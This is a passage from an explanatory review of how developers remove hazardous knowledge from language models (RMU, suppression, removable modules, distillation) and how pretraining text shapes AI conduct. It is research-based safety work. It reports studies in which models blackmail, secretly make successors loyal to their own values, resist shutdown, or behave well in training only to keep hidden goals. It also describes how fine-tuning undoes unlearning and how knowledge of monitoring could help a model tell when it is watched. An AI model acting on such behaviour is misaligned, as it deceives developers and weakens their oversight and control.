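The forget loss is low when the model performs badly on the unwanted subject, and the retain loss is low when it performs as well as before on everything else. The number α sets the balance between them. Without the retain loss, the easiest way to worsen a model's performance on virology would be to degrade the whole model.

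Methods differ mainly in how they define the forget loss. Gradient difference trains the model to assign low probability to the forget texts. MaxEnt (maximising entropy) trains it towards giving every possible next token equal probability. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the model's internal activations rather than its outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and the weapons-related test questions that later filtering studies adopted.

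As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. RMU picks one layer and a random direction u, a vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout. The two losses are:

**L_forget = average of ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget texts**

**L_retain = average of ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain texts**

M_new(t) is the activation of token t in the model that is changing, M_old(t) is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, and c sets the size of the target activation. The double bars mean vector length.

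Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8):

- A token in a virology paper has the activation (1, 2). It adds (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the forget loss.
- Training moves this activation to (5, 7), and its contribution falls to 2.
- Meanwhile, a token in an ordinary article drifts from (3, 1) to (3, 1.5). This adds 0.25 to the retain loss, which pulls the activation back towards its old value.

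After enough training, every virology token produces roughly the same large and meaningless activation, so the later layers receive little useful information. Li and colleagues needed to change the weights of only three layers, which saves memory.

RMU performed well on ordinary tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on the general exam MMLU.

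| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The three older methods that the team tried on Zephyr-7B either left most of the biology score intact or badly damaged general ability. RMU also lowered scores on 122 especially sensitive biology questions that the team had kept private. An automated search for a prompt to extract an answer succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But the team ran that search on only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. RMU was imprecise, sharply lowering scores on introductory virology and computer security.

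Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters so few layers. They left fine-tuning out of their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before users get access. Publishers of open-weight models can't ensure that unlearning is the last step, since users can fine-tune the released weights.

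### Knowledge that is still there

The clearest evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge comes from Lee and colleagues. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second model of the same size, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. No practical unlearning method could match the oracle this closely, because a developer normally has no oracle to copy.

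The team then fine-tuned both models on Korean. The bilingual model regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The result was the same when the team tried to remove multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. All three models had nearly the same outputs before the fine-tuning, so no test of their answers could have revealed which one still held the missing ability in its weights.

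The problem also appears in more realistic tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well on their biology questions before any tampering, but circuit breaking was much easier to undo. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text restored it to the level of an unfiltered model. It took 13 million tokens after RMU, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained without the biology articles. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed subjects reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt.

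Harmless fine-tuning can undo other methods besides circuit breaking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* that current unlearning methods can fail even after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

One proposed explanation for why unlearning methods fail is that they change the parts of the model that express the knowledge but not the parts that store it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) attributes the failures to "cover layers", which hide harmful knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model. Its method is to look for the layers with the most harmful knowledge and apply unlearning to them separately.

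Newer methods are more robust. Wang and colleagues add a loss term meant to keep the unlearning stable under later fine-tuning, and report that it clearly outperforms RMU on several kinds of task. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 30 times the robustness of earlier methods on cybersecurity questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The study tests robustness well, by retraining the model on 80% of the removed material and asking about the other 20%. If the model can then answer, the knowledge must have survived the unlearning, because the retraining did not supply it.

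A 30-fold improvement over fragile unlearning methods is hard to compare with filtering the pretraining data, because Meta hasn't published Llama's training corpus, so outsiders can't retrain the model on a filtered version. In February 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* still described unlearning techniques as fragile.

### Training against the removed text

These comparisons all seem to favour filtering, but another method might make it even harder to teach a model the excluded knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested whether using the rejected documents as negative examples works better than discarding them. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain, as Rathi and Radford had done.

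A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the most medical ones until they had cut 20% of the corpus's tokens. They kept the top quarter of this removed text, 5% of the corpus, for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the medical text in the opposite direction, a technique called gradient ascent. Leaving aside the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

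**ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(general text)**

**suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)**

Here θ is the model's weights and η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the model's prediction error grows fastest. An ordinary step moves against the gradient to improve the predictions, while a suppression step moves along it to worsen them. The multiplier c was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. Suppression increased training compute by about 2% and memory use by a third to a half.

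Glarou and Jaggi compared this with document filtering alone, with Rathi and Radford's token filtering, and with RMU. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers and measured how many tokens it took before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the counts in millions of tokens.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with document filtering |
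|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Suppression gave more than twice the resistance of any alternative at every model size, and its advantage grew as models got larger. The largest suppressed model needed about nine times as much medical text as the token-filtered one and nearly fourteen times as much as the one with RMU.

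Before the fine-tuning, the largest RMU model scored lower on medical questions than the largest suppressed model, but its score recovered far sooner. A low score before fine-tuning is evidently a poor guide to how long the score will stay low.

The suppressed models predicted ordinary web text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, though they did slightly worse on exam questions. Their performance dropped more in biology, the subject closest to medicine. In the smallest model, suppression reduced biology performance more than any other method did, but in the largest the drop was smaller than with token filtering or RMU and only a little larger than with document filtering.

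Gradient ascent's success is surprising because it tends to damage a model's general abilities when developers apply it after training. Glarou and Jaggi tried six other ways of suppressing the subject in their smallest model, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general ability. They suggest that the ordinary training steps between suppression steps keep reinforcing useful predictions, so the suppression steps don't have to train the model on what to predict instead.

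Optimisers keep a running record of past gradients. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the smallest model's error on medical papers rose much further than with separate records, but nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the record also severely damaged the model's performance on biology.

Timing had a more mixed effect. The 521-million-parameter model was 16 times as resistant as a filtered one when suppression began 60% of the way through training, compared with 14 times when it began at the start, but the late start did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology.

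### What suppression changes about the case for filtering

The usual argument for filtering, that a model can't reveal what it never learned, still holds. But such a model can be taught the subject later, and Glarou and Jaggi's results suggest that training can make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the subject. The oracle, a model trained without the data, is the right standard for a developer who wants a model to be as it would have been without that data, but it doesn't limit how resistant to tampering a model can be.

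Unlike filtering, suppression trains the model on the medical documents, although it pushes the model away from them. The developer can no longer say that those documents had no influence on the weights, which matters if a rights holder or a patient asked for their removal. Classifier errors also do more harm under suppression. If the classifier mislabels a good biology article, filtering merely leaves it out, but suppression may train the model against it. The researchers therefore chose a strict threshold for the suppression set. On test documents, 94% of the documents it selected were medical, but it found only about half of all the medical documents.

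The experiment is also weaker evidence against filtering than the 20-fold figure suggests. Every model eventually caught up with the unfiltered one, and the 2.09 million tokens for the largest suppressed model were only about 0.01% of its pretraining data. In contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind their unfiltered counterpart after 300 million tokens. Part of the difference is probably due to the measure, because a model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts.

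Glarou and Jaggi's own results on medical questions point the same way. In a longer fine-tuning run, the suppressed models stayed behind the document-filtered ones throughout, but by the end they were no worse at medical questions than the token-filtered models. The large lead over token filtering therefore applies to predicting medical text and may not last for answering questions. Nobody has yet combined suppression with token filtering, which might work better than either alone.

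The comparison with unlearning is also narrow, because the researchers applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered text. This tested whether unlearning adds anything to filtering, and it added a little, making the model 34% to 47% more resistant. They did not test RMU on a model that had learned medicine from the full corpus, which is the situation unlearning is meant for.

Suppression depends partly on filtering. In the smallest model, suppression increased resistance even on the unfiltered corpus, but combining it with filtering gave a much better balance between resistance and general ability. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering becomes more important as models grow, because a large model trained on medical text might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge while still satisfying the suppression steps. They trained each model only once, studied only one harmless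 subject, and used models far smaller than leading systems.

### Putting knowledge where developers can remove it

Suppression, like filtering, produces a single model that makes sensitive knowledge unavailable to every user. Anthropic has explored an alternative that confines this knowledge to a removable part of the weights. It builds on a technique from *Gradient Routing* (2024), in which the developer specifies which parts of the network may learn from each piece of training data.

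Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. In each block of the network, they reserved a small share of the parameters for the forget domain. In their Wikipedia model, which had 254 million parameters, this was one attention head out of 32 and 64 hidden units out of 4,096. Training then depended on the label of the text:

- Text with a biology label changed only the reserved parameters.
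- Text with a confident non-biology label passed through the model with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest learned to work without them.
- Unlabelled text, which was most of the corpus, trained the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero. The remaining model needed as much biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with the stricter of two filters did. That filter had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

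Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once some labelled biology has shaped the reserved parameters, unlabelled biology tends to change those parameters too, because they are already active on that subject. Shilov and colleagues measured what escapes into the rest of the model as leakage:

**leakage = number of forget-domain tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ number of unlabelled forget-domain tokens in training**

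In an experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, they tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

- leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.007

Under a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With the other method, leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models were extremely small, but if leakage kept falling in larger ones, that would ease the worry that large models learn too much from the few documents a filter overlooks.

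Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. In models with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised private code. After training, the developer can switch each subject's modules on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Filtering would require 16 separate runs.

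The team mainly compared five of these combinations, one with no module active and four with a single module each. GRAM's results were close to those of five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. They stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between models with and without knowledge of a subject, measured by prediction error, was wider in larger models, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's results for filtering.

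Roland and colleagues compared methods using a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is missing. When only half of the training text had labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the filtered models. Filtering left most of the ability in place because the models learned normally from the unlabelled half.

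A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. The team trained a model on the corpus with the sensitive text filtered out, then taught each subject to a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. But unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were active.

GRAM has not yet been shown to work in a finished product. Its tampering tests used only about half a million tokens from each subject, and the team does not know how post-training would affect the separation. Subjects may also overlap too much to separate cleanly. A company that hosts the model has to protect the sensitive modules from theft, while one that publishes the weights can delete those modules first.

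### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee and colleagues found that the model trained from random weights to imitate the oracle had learned the oracle's behaviour without any hidden knowledge of Korean. They therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it, meaning they trained a new model with random starting weights to reproduce its outputs. In most of their tests, the new model resisted relearning far better than the unlearned one, and sometimes almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

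A student model that starts from random weights learns to copy its teacher's outputs on the training texts but has no direct access to any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights. This fits the research on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed most readily between models with the same starting weights.

Distilling into a completely new model costs nearly as much as pretraining, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairs them by distillation:

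**θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N**

N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α (unrelated to the α in the unlearning loss) sets how much of the unlearned model to discard, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. Higher values of α made the resulting model more resistant but required more training to repair it.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires classifying every document. These figures come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as Korean and multiplication. On the weapons-related questions, UNDO also made a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters more resistant, but the model's MMLU score fell by nearly five points on average. The team attributes the drop to the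 short repair phase, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For them, unlearning first would add little to the cost.

### When unlearning is the better choice

Unlearning takes far less compute than pretraining a model on filtered data. At six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training Comma-2T, which is the same size, took about 8.4 × 10²², or 200,000 times as many. A developer can also try unlearning on a finished model, check the results and try again, whereas a mistake in a pretraining filter may not become apparent until the training budget has been spent.

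The difference matters most when a problem is discovered after a model has been trained. Suppose biologists find that a technique in thousands of published papers makes a pathogen easier to produce. A company could apply unlearning to its current model within days and add the topic to the filter for its next one. If it relied on filtering alone, it would serve the existing model unchanged until it had trained a replacement.

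Unlearning's weak resistance to fine-tuning also matters less when a company keeps a model behind its own interface, because users can't change the weights directly. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning again afterwards. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original. Unlearning then backs up the model's refusals, because a user who gets past them still has to extract the unlearned knowledge.

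A deletion request is hard to satisfy with approximate unlearning. The model may stop repeating someone's medical history, but the company can't honestly say that the history no longer affects the weights. Only exact unlearning supports that claim. If an open-weight model has already been released, unlearning changes only the copies downloaded afterwards, because people may still have the original.

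Developers can also combine the two methods. Adding circuit breaking to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made it harder for the models to use dangerous text from a prompt. It also made them more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to direct manipulation of their activations.

The table compares the methods on the first four claims a guarantee can include. The last column covers the developer's own ability to restore the knowledge for legitimate use.

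| Method | Documents absent from training | Information absent from training | Capability missing | Resistance to tampering | Cost | Reversible by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before pretraining | Yes, apart from filter errors | Partly, since copies and paraphrases may remain | Largely, unless the prompt supplies the information | Substantial but limited | Low if planned in advance, a new training run if not | Only by further training |
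| Exact unlearning by retraining | Yes, for the data on the list | Partly, for the same reason as filtering | Depends on what the remaining data teach | About the same as filtering | A full training run | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights |
| Approximate unlearning | No | No | Often, according to ordinary tests | Usually weak, though improving | Very low | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights |
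| Filtering with suppression | No, because the model trains against some of them | No | Largely | Higher than filtering in models of up to 1 billion parameters | About 2% more training compute | Only by further training |
| Removable parameters | No | No | Largely, once the parameters are gone | Close to filtering in small models | From almost nothing to about 6% more training compute | Yes, if the developer keeps the parameters |
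| Unlearning, then distillation | No | No | Largely | Close to filtering in the best small-scale tests | Up to 60–80% of retraining with UNDO, more with a completely new model | Yes, if the developer keeps the old weights |

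## How training data shapes a model's conduct

Filtering and unlearning mostly concern what a model knows. Training text also affects what a model does with its knowledge, because a corpus shows how people insult one another, how swindlers talk and how AI systems supposedly behave. Researchers have studied this influence on conduct for less time than the effects of missing knowledge, and the results on conduct conflict more.

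### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If a text introduces the speaker as an AI assistant, a base model has to predict what an AI assistant would do next, and it can draw only on the material about AI in its training corpus. That material includes user manuals and news reports, but also films in which computers turn on their crews and technical essays on how a future system might deceive its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the spread of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when making these predictions.

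Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in March 2025 that this prior could make models dangerous. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) argues that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. The forecast would then help bring about what it describes, which Turner called self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means pursuing aims that developers and users don't want, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Turner added that such text might help a model get around monitoring and security measures. That second danger comes from the model's knowledge, so a developer could address it with an ordinary content filter.

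The hypothesis assumes that a model can read a general statement about AI systems and later apply it to itself. GPT-4o did something similar in the experiments with invented chatbots, when it used facts from fine-tuning to recognise a chatbot by its behaviour. But recognising a character is easier than acquiring its goals. Turner says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

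One commenter on Turner's post argued that even if everyone who worries about AI stopped publishing, the missing text would be too small to matter among trillions of tokens. Souly and colleagues' experiments weaken this objection a little, since 250 planted documents were enough to teach models of very different sizes to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, though this is a much simpler habit than treachery.

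Another reader proposed fine-tuning a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it got worse. Someone replied that similar evidence already existed, and that a better experiment would scatter such text through the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues later ran such an experiment.

### The case that post-training matters more

Many developers assume that pretraining produces a fairly neutral model and that post-training gives it its character. Research on Google's Gemini models supports the second assumption. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, start from their team's finding that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes many of these models' safety-related properties. SFT is the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher.

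A version of Gemini whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) showed three traits that other models did not: it expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The blackmail and the confusion about dates came largely from the teacher, the model that wrote the answers used in SFT. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, while dropping the same prompts from the training data did not.

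Engels and Nanda removed blackmail by an AI system, a behaviour that someone might blame on science fiction, by changing a few example answers. This doesn't refute Turner's hypothesis, because the teacher must have acquired its tendencies somewhere, possibly in pretraining. But it does show that developers shouldn't assume the pretraining corpus is to blame for bad conduct in a finished model. The study also gives reason to doubt content rules in general, since removing visibly bad examples from the fine-tuning data often did little.

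Tice and colleagues give two reasons why the prior still matters. First, they cite research suggesting that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, an effect called alignment elasticity. Second, early in post-training, a model that already has unwanted goals and recognises that it is in training might behave well only to stop the training from changing those goals. Its good test scores would then be weak evidence of how it would act later. A better prior could lower this risk even if post-training alone produced the same scores, but nobody has tested whether it does.

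### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, then another 50 billion in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses longer and better documents. The models differed as follows:

- The **unfiltered** model read ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
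- The **filtered** model read the same text after a list of keywords had screened out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
- The **misalignment-added** model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of model-written documents in which AI systems behave badly.
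- The **alignment-added** model read the unfiltered text plus about 1% of model-written documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The added documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries. Six language models wrote nearly 15 million of them, or about 11 billion tokens.

To measure conduct, the team used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from well-known texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. The bad action always gives the model something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values while the successor appears to follow the developers' specification. The team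 asked every question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the added documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents for them, so they show whether an effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices by the base models.

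| Model | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| Misalignment-added | 51 | 40 |
| Alignment-added | 9 | 6 |

The difference between the unfiltered and filtered models is good evidence that ordinary text about AI affects how a base model answers these questions. It is weaker evidence that stories of treacherous AI are the cause, because the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion. The experiment doesn't show whether a much narrower filter would have worked as well.

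The rise from 45% to 51% is harder to interpret. Choosing at random between the two options would produce the bad choice 50% of the time, so neither the unfiltered nor the misalignment-added model clearly preferred the bad choice. Perhaps neither strongly predicted either action from an AI assistant. For each article question, the misalignment-added model had also been trained on an average of 2,780 documents in which an AI system did the wrong thing, yet it still chose the right action about half the time. Those documents made no difference on the textbook questions.

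The effect was much smaller than it would be if models simply copied whatever AI they read about. Timing seems to be part of the reason. The base model's rate of bad choices rose further when the team added the bad documents only near the end of training.

### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

Adding examples of AI systems behaving well had a far larger effect than filtering out examples of them behaving badly. On the article questions, the good examples lowered the rate of bad choices by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering. On the textbook questions, they lowered it from 40% to 6%. Tice and colleagues also combined the two methods and found that the combination did about as well as good examples alone.

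This is a practical advantage, since a developer doesn't need to decide which of several hundred million documents give a bad impression of AI. But it also means that the most effective method in the study doesn't restrict the data. It resembles post-training done earlier, with documents about AI systems instead of conversations with one.

The test may also favour this method. Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same style, and the good option usually involves deferring to the developers or being open with them. A model could learn to recognise such options without developing a general tendency to act that way. The team acknowledges that choosing between two written options is much simpler than doing a long task with tools, which its models were too weak to do.

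### What survives further training

The team then post-trained all four models in the same way, using 2.15 million example conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and 270,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. In the next test, the models had a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The alignment-added model chose badly on 9% of the article questions and the unfiltered model on 34%, so post-training had not erased the difference between them.

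Other results fit the hypothesis less well. The misalignment-added model made bad choices more often than the unfiltered model before post-training but less often afterwards. When the team added the bad documents only late in training, the increase persisted after post-training. The team suggests, but did not test, that early exposure may have helped the model learn what bad conduct looks like, which later training could then discourage.

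Post-training also made the alignment-added model slightly worse in some tests. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the data. The documents they added were about deception and seeking power, while the safety conversations mostly trained the models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests.

A developer can use good examples without training a new model from scratch. The team took a finished base model and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from the good documents. After post-training, this model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Training on the documents late used about a tenth as much added text, so a company could try several versions on one existing base model.

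In an early draft, the team reported that later fine-tuning on harmless data, namely ordinary exam questions and Python exercises, undid the benefits of post-training in the unfiltered and misalignment-added models, but not in the other two. This suggested that a good prior protects a model when later training weakens other safeguards. The team then repeated the test with roughly a hundred times more data, got a negative result and concluded that it had read too much into the first one. The published paper claims only that the effects of pretraining persist through this kind of fine-tuning. None of these tests involved an attacker deliberately trying to make the model behave badly.

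The added documents reduced the models' abilities somewhat. The table gives percentage scores on some of the seven benchmarks after post-training, and the average over all seven.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 48 |
| Alignment-added, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
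| Alignment-added, midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Alignment-added, after midtraining | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

The average loss was two to four points, which the paper describes as minimal, but losses on some individual tests were larger. The model that read good examples throughout lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA, and its PIQA score was only five points above guessing. The two late versions lost six points on MMLU. Some of this may be chance, since the team could afford only one run of each kind, but a company selling a general-purpose model would want to find out before accepting the method.

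### Problems with a model that knows nothing about AI

A model that has never read about AI might behave badly for other reasons. Someone could ask it to manage other AI systems, or to decide whether to report a dangerous flaw in its own instructions, without it knowing why such situations worry people. Ignorance doesn't reliably make a model cautious. When Willison asked the vintage model talkie for an SVG image of a pelican on a bicycle, it replied that someone had generated such an SVG in 1860 and described the pelican's posture. A model with no concept of an AI system might invent facts about itself just as confidently.

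Tice and colleagues largely agree with this objection and use it to explain why filtering had a weak effect. Their good documents often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action, sees why it would be useful, and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no AI systems in such situations, so the model had few examples to draw on when a question described one. They compare this with inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers state during fine-tuning that an example shows unwanted behaviour, which can stop the behaviour from spreading to other situations.

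They still see a use for narrow filters. A detailed account of how companies monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching, and good examples wouldn't remove that knowledge. They suggest that developers add good examples, put existing discussion of misaligned AI into a better context, and filter out only the most harmful material. Filtering is better suited to removing technical descriptions of monitoring systems than to shaping character, because such descriptions are a definite body of knowledge, much like the virology papers that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

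### Tests on other models

Later research has tested the method in more realistic conditions, mostly by adding documents during midtraining. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) describes the evidence for the robustness of the effects as mixed. In one study, documents about a model's constitution, a written statement of the values it should follow, improved its behaviour in new tasks that required it to act as an agent, and the improvement persisted after reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason at length, and there was no clear improvement in realistic conversations or agent tasks.

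Other studies found that the benefits weakened when a model had to resist active pressure, or that they varied with the training settings and cues in the prompt. The wording of the documents also matters, because models can learn imperfectly from text that contains negations. A document about an AI system that decides not to deceive its developers could therefore teach a model to deceive them, although the low rates of bad choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment suggest that their documents did not have this effect.

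The result about reasoning is the most important for current models. Leading companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning and reasoning training. Tice and colleagues used neither, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. They cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, but nobody knows whether that holds for good examples of AI conduct. Each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, so few groups outside the large companies could repeat the experiment at a larger scale.

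### Emergent misalignment

Developers can also accidentally make a model behave badly by fine-tuning it on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known experiment, Owain Evans and other researchers fine-tuned a GPT model on a small amount of insecure code, and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. In an interview introduced by Qureshi, Evans described models that suggested stealing cargo from ships and added members of Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. Other researchers have since produced the effect with different kinds of bad examples, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had no safety training.

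Evans thinks the model is most likely playing a role. A model trained on examples of an assistant handing over insecure code without comment could learn only to write insecure code. It could also learn that the assistant is a malicious character, and then behave as that character would on any subject. The obvious source of that character is pretraining.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for these characters inside four open-weight models. They compared each model's internal features before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. The fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and characters who ignore safety rules, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.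 When the team artificially strengthened single features, well-behaved models gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

The team then tested whether human-written text is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably produce it, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers with the same content did, even when the model being trained had not written them. For a finished model, training on text about a villain appears to be much less harmful than training on a villain's answers. The documents came at the end of training, though, so the result is weak evidence of what the same text does over an entire pretraining run.

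If the role-playing explanation is right, filtering out stories about bad AI would not prevent emergent misalignment, because a model could take on the character of a human criminal instead. Consistent with this, Tice and colleagues found that good examples of AI conduct in pretraining did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

### Talkie as a control

Almost all modern models have learned from the web, either directly or through text written by other models. Levine and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to know whether a finding about language models applies to language in general or only to the web. If ten modern models all develop emergent misalignment, the cause could be something in human writing of any period or two decades of online argument about dangerous AI.

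Talkie offers a way to separate these explanations, because the people who wrote its pretraining text had never read about modern AI. In October 2026, Nick Levine, one of talkie's makers, and David Africa, a co-author of *Alignment Pretraining*, reported that they had reproduced both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning in talkie. To produce emergent misalignment, they needed fine-tuning data that suited the period. A model that has never seen a computer program could hardly recognise insecure Python code as the work of a malicious author.

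The result shows that a model can develop emergent misalignment without having read about modern AI systems. The books, newspapers and court reports of 1930 contain many poisoners, forgers and fraudsters, and those characters may be enough to produce the effect. The result also makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to web text. Subliminal learning is less surprising, because Cloud and colleagues' proof depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights, whatever text they have read.

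The experiment does not show that writing about AI is harmless. Emergent misalignment begins with bad examples in fine-tuning, while Turner's hypothesis concerns a model that was not trained on such examples but predicts that an AI assistant will be treacherous. Modern text about AI could also make emergent misalignment stronger or easier to trigger. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning talkie and its modern twin on the same bad examples. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for this kind of controlled comparison. The examples would have to make sense to both models, because otherwise a difference in misalignment might only reflect a difference in understanding.

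Talkie isn't a perfect control either. Some later text leaked into its pretraining data, though it is unlikely to have learned much about AI from a few documents from the 1940s. The conversational version is a bigger problem because its post-training used Claude models, from which it could have learned a modern idea of how an AI assistant behaves. The base model is therefore the better choice for these experiments.

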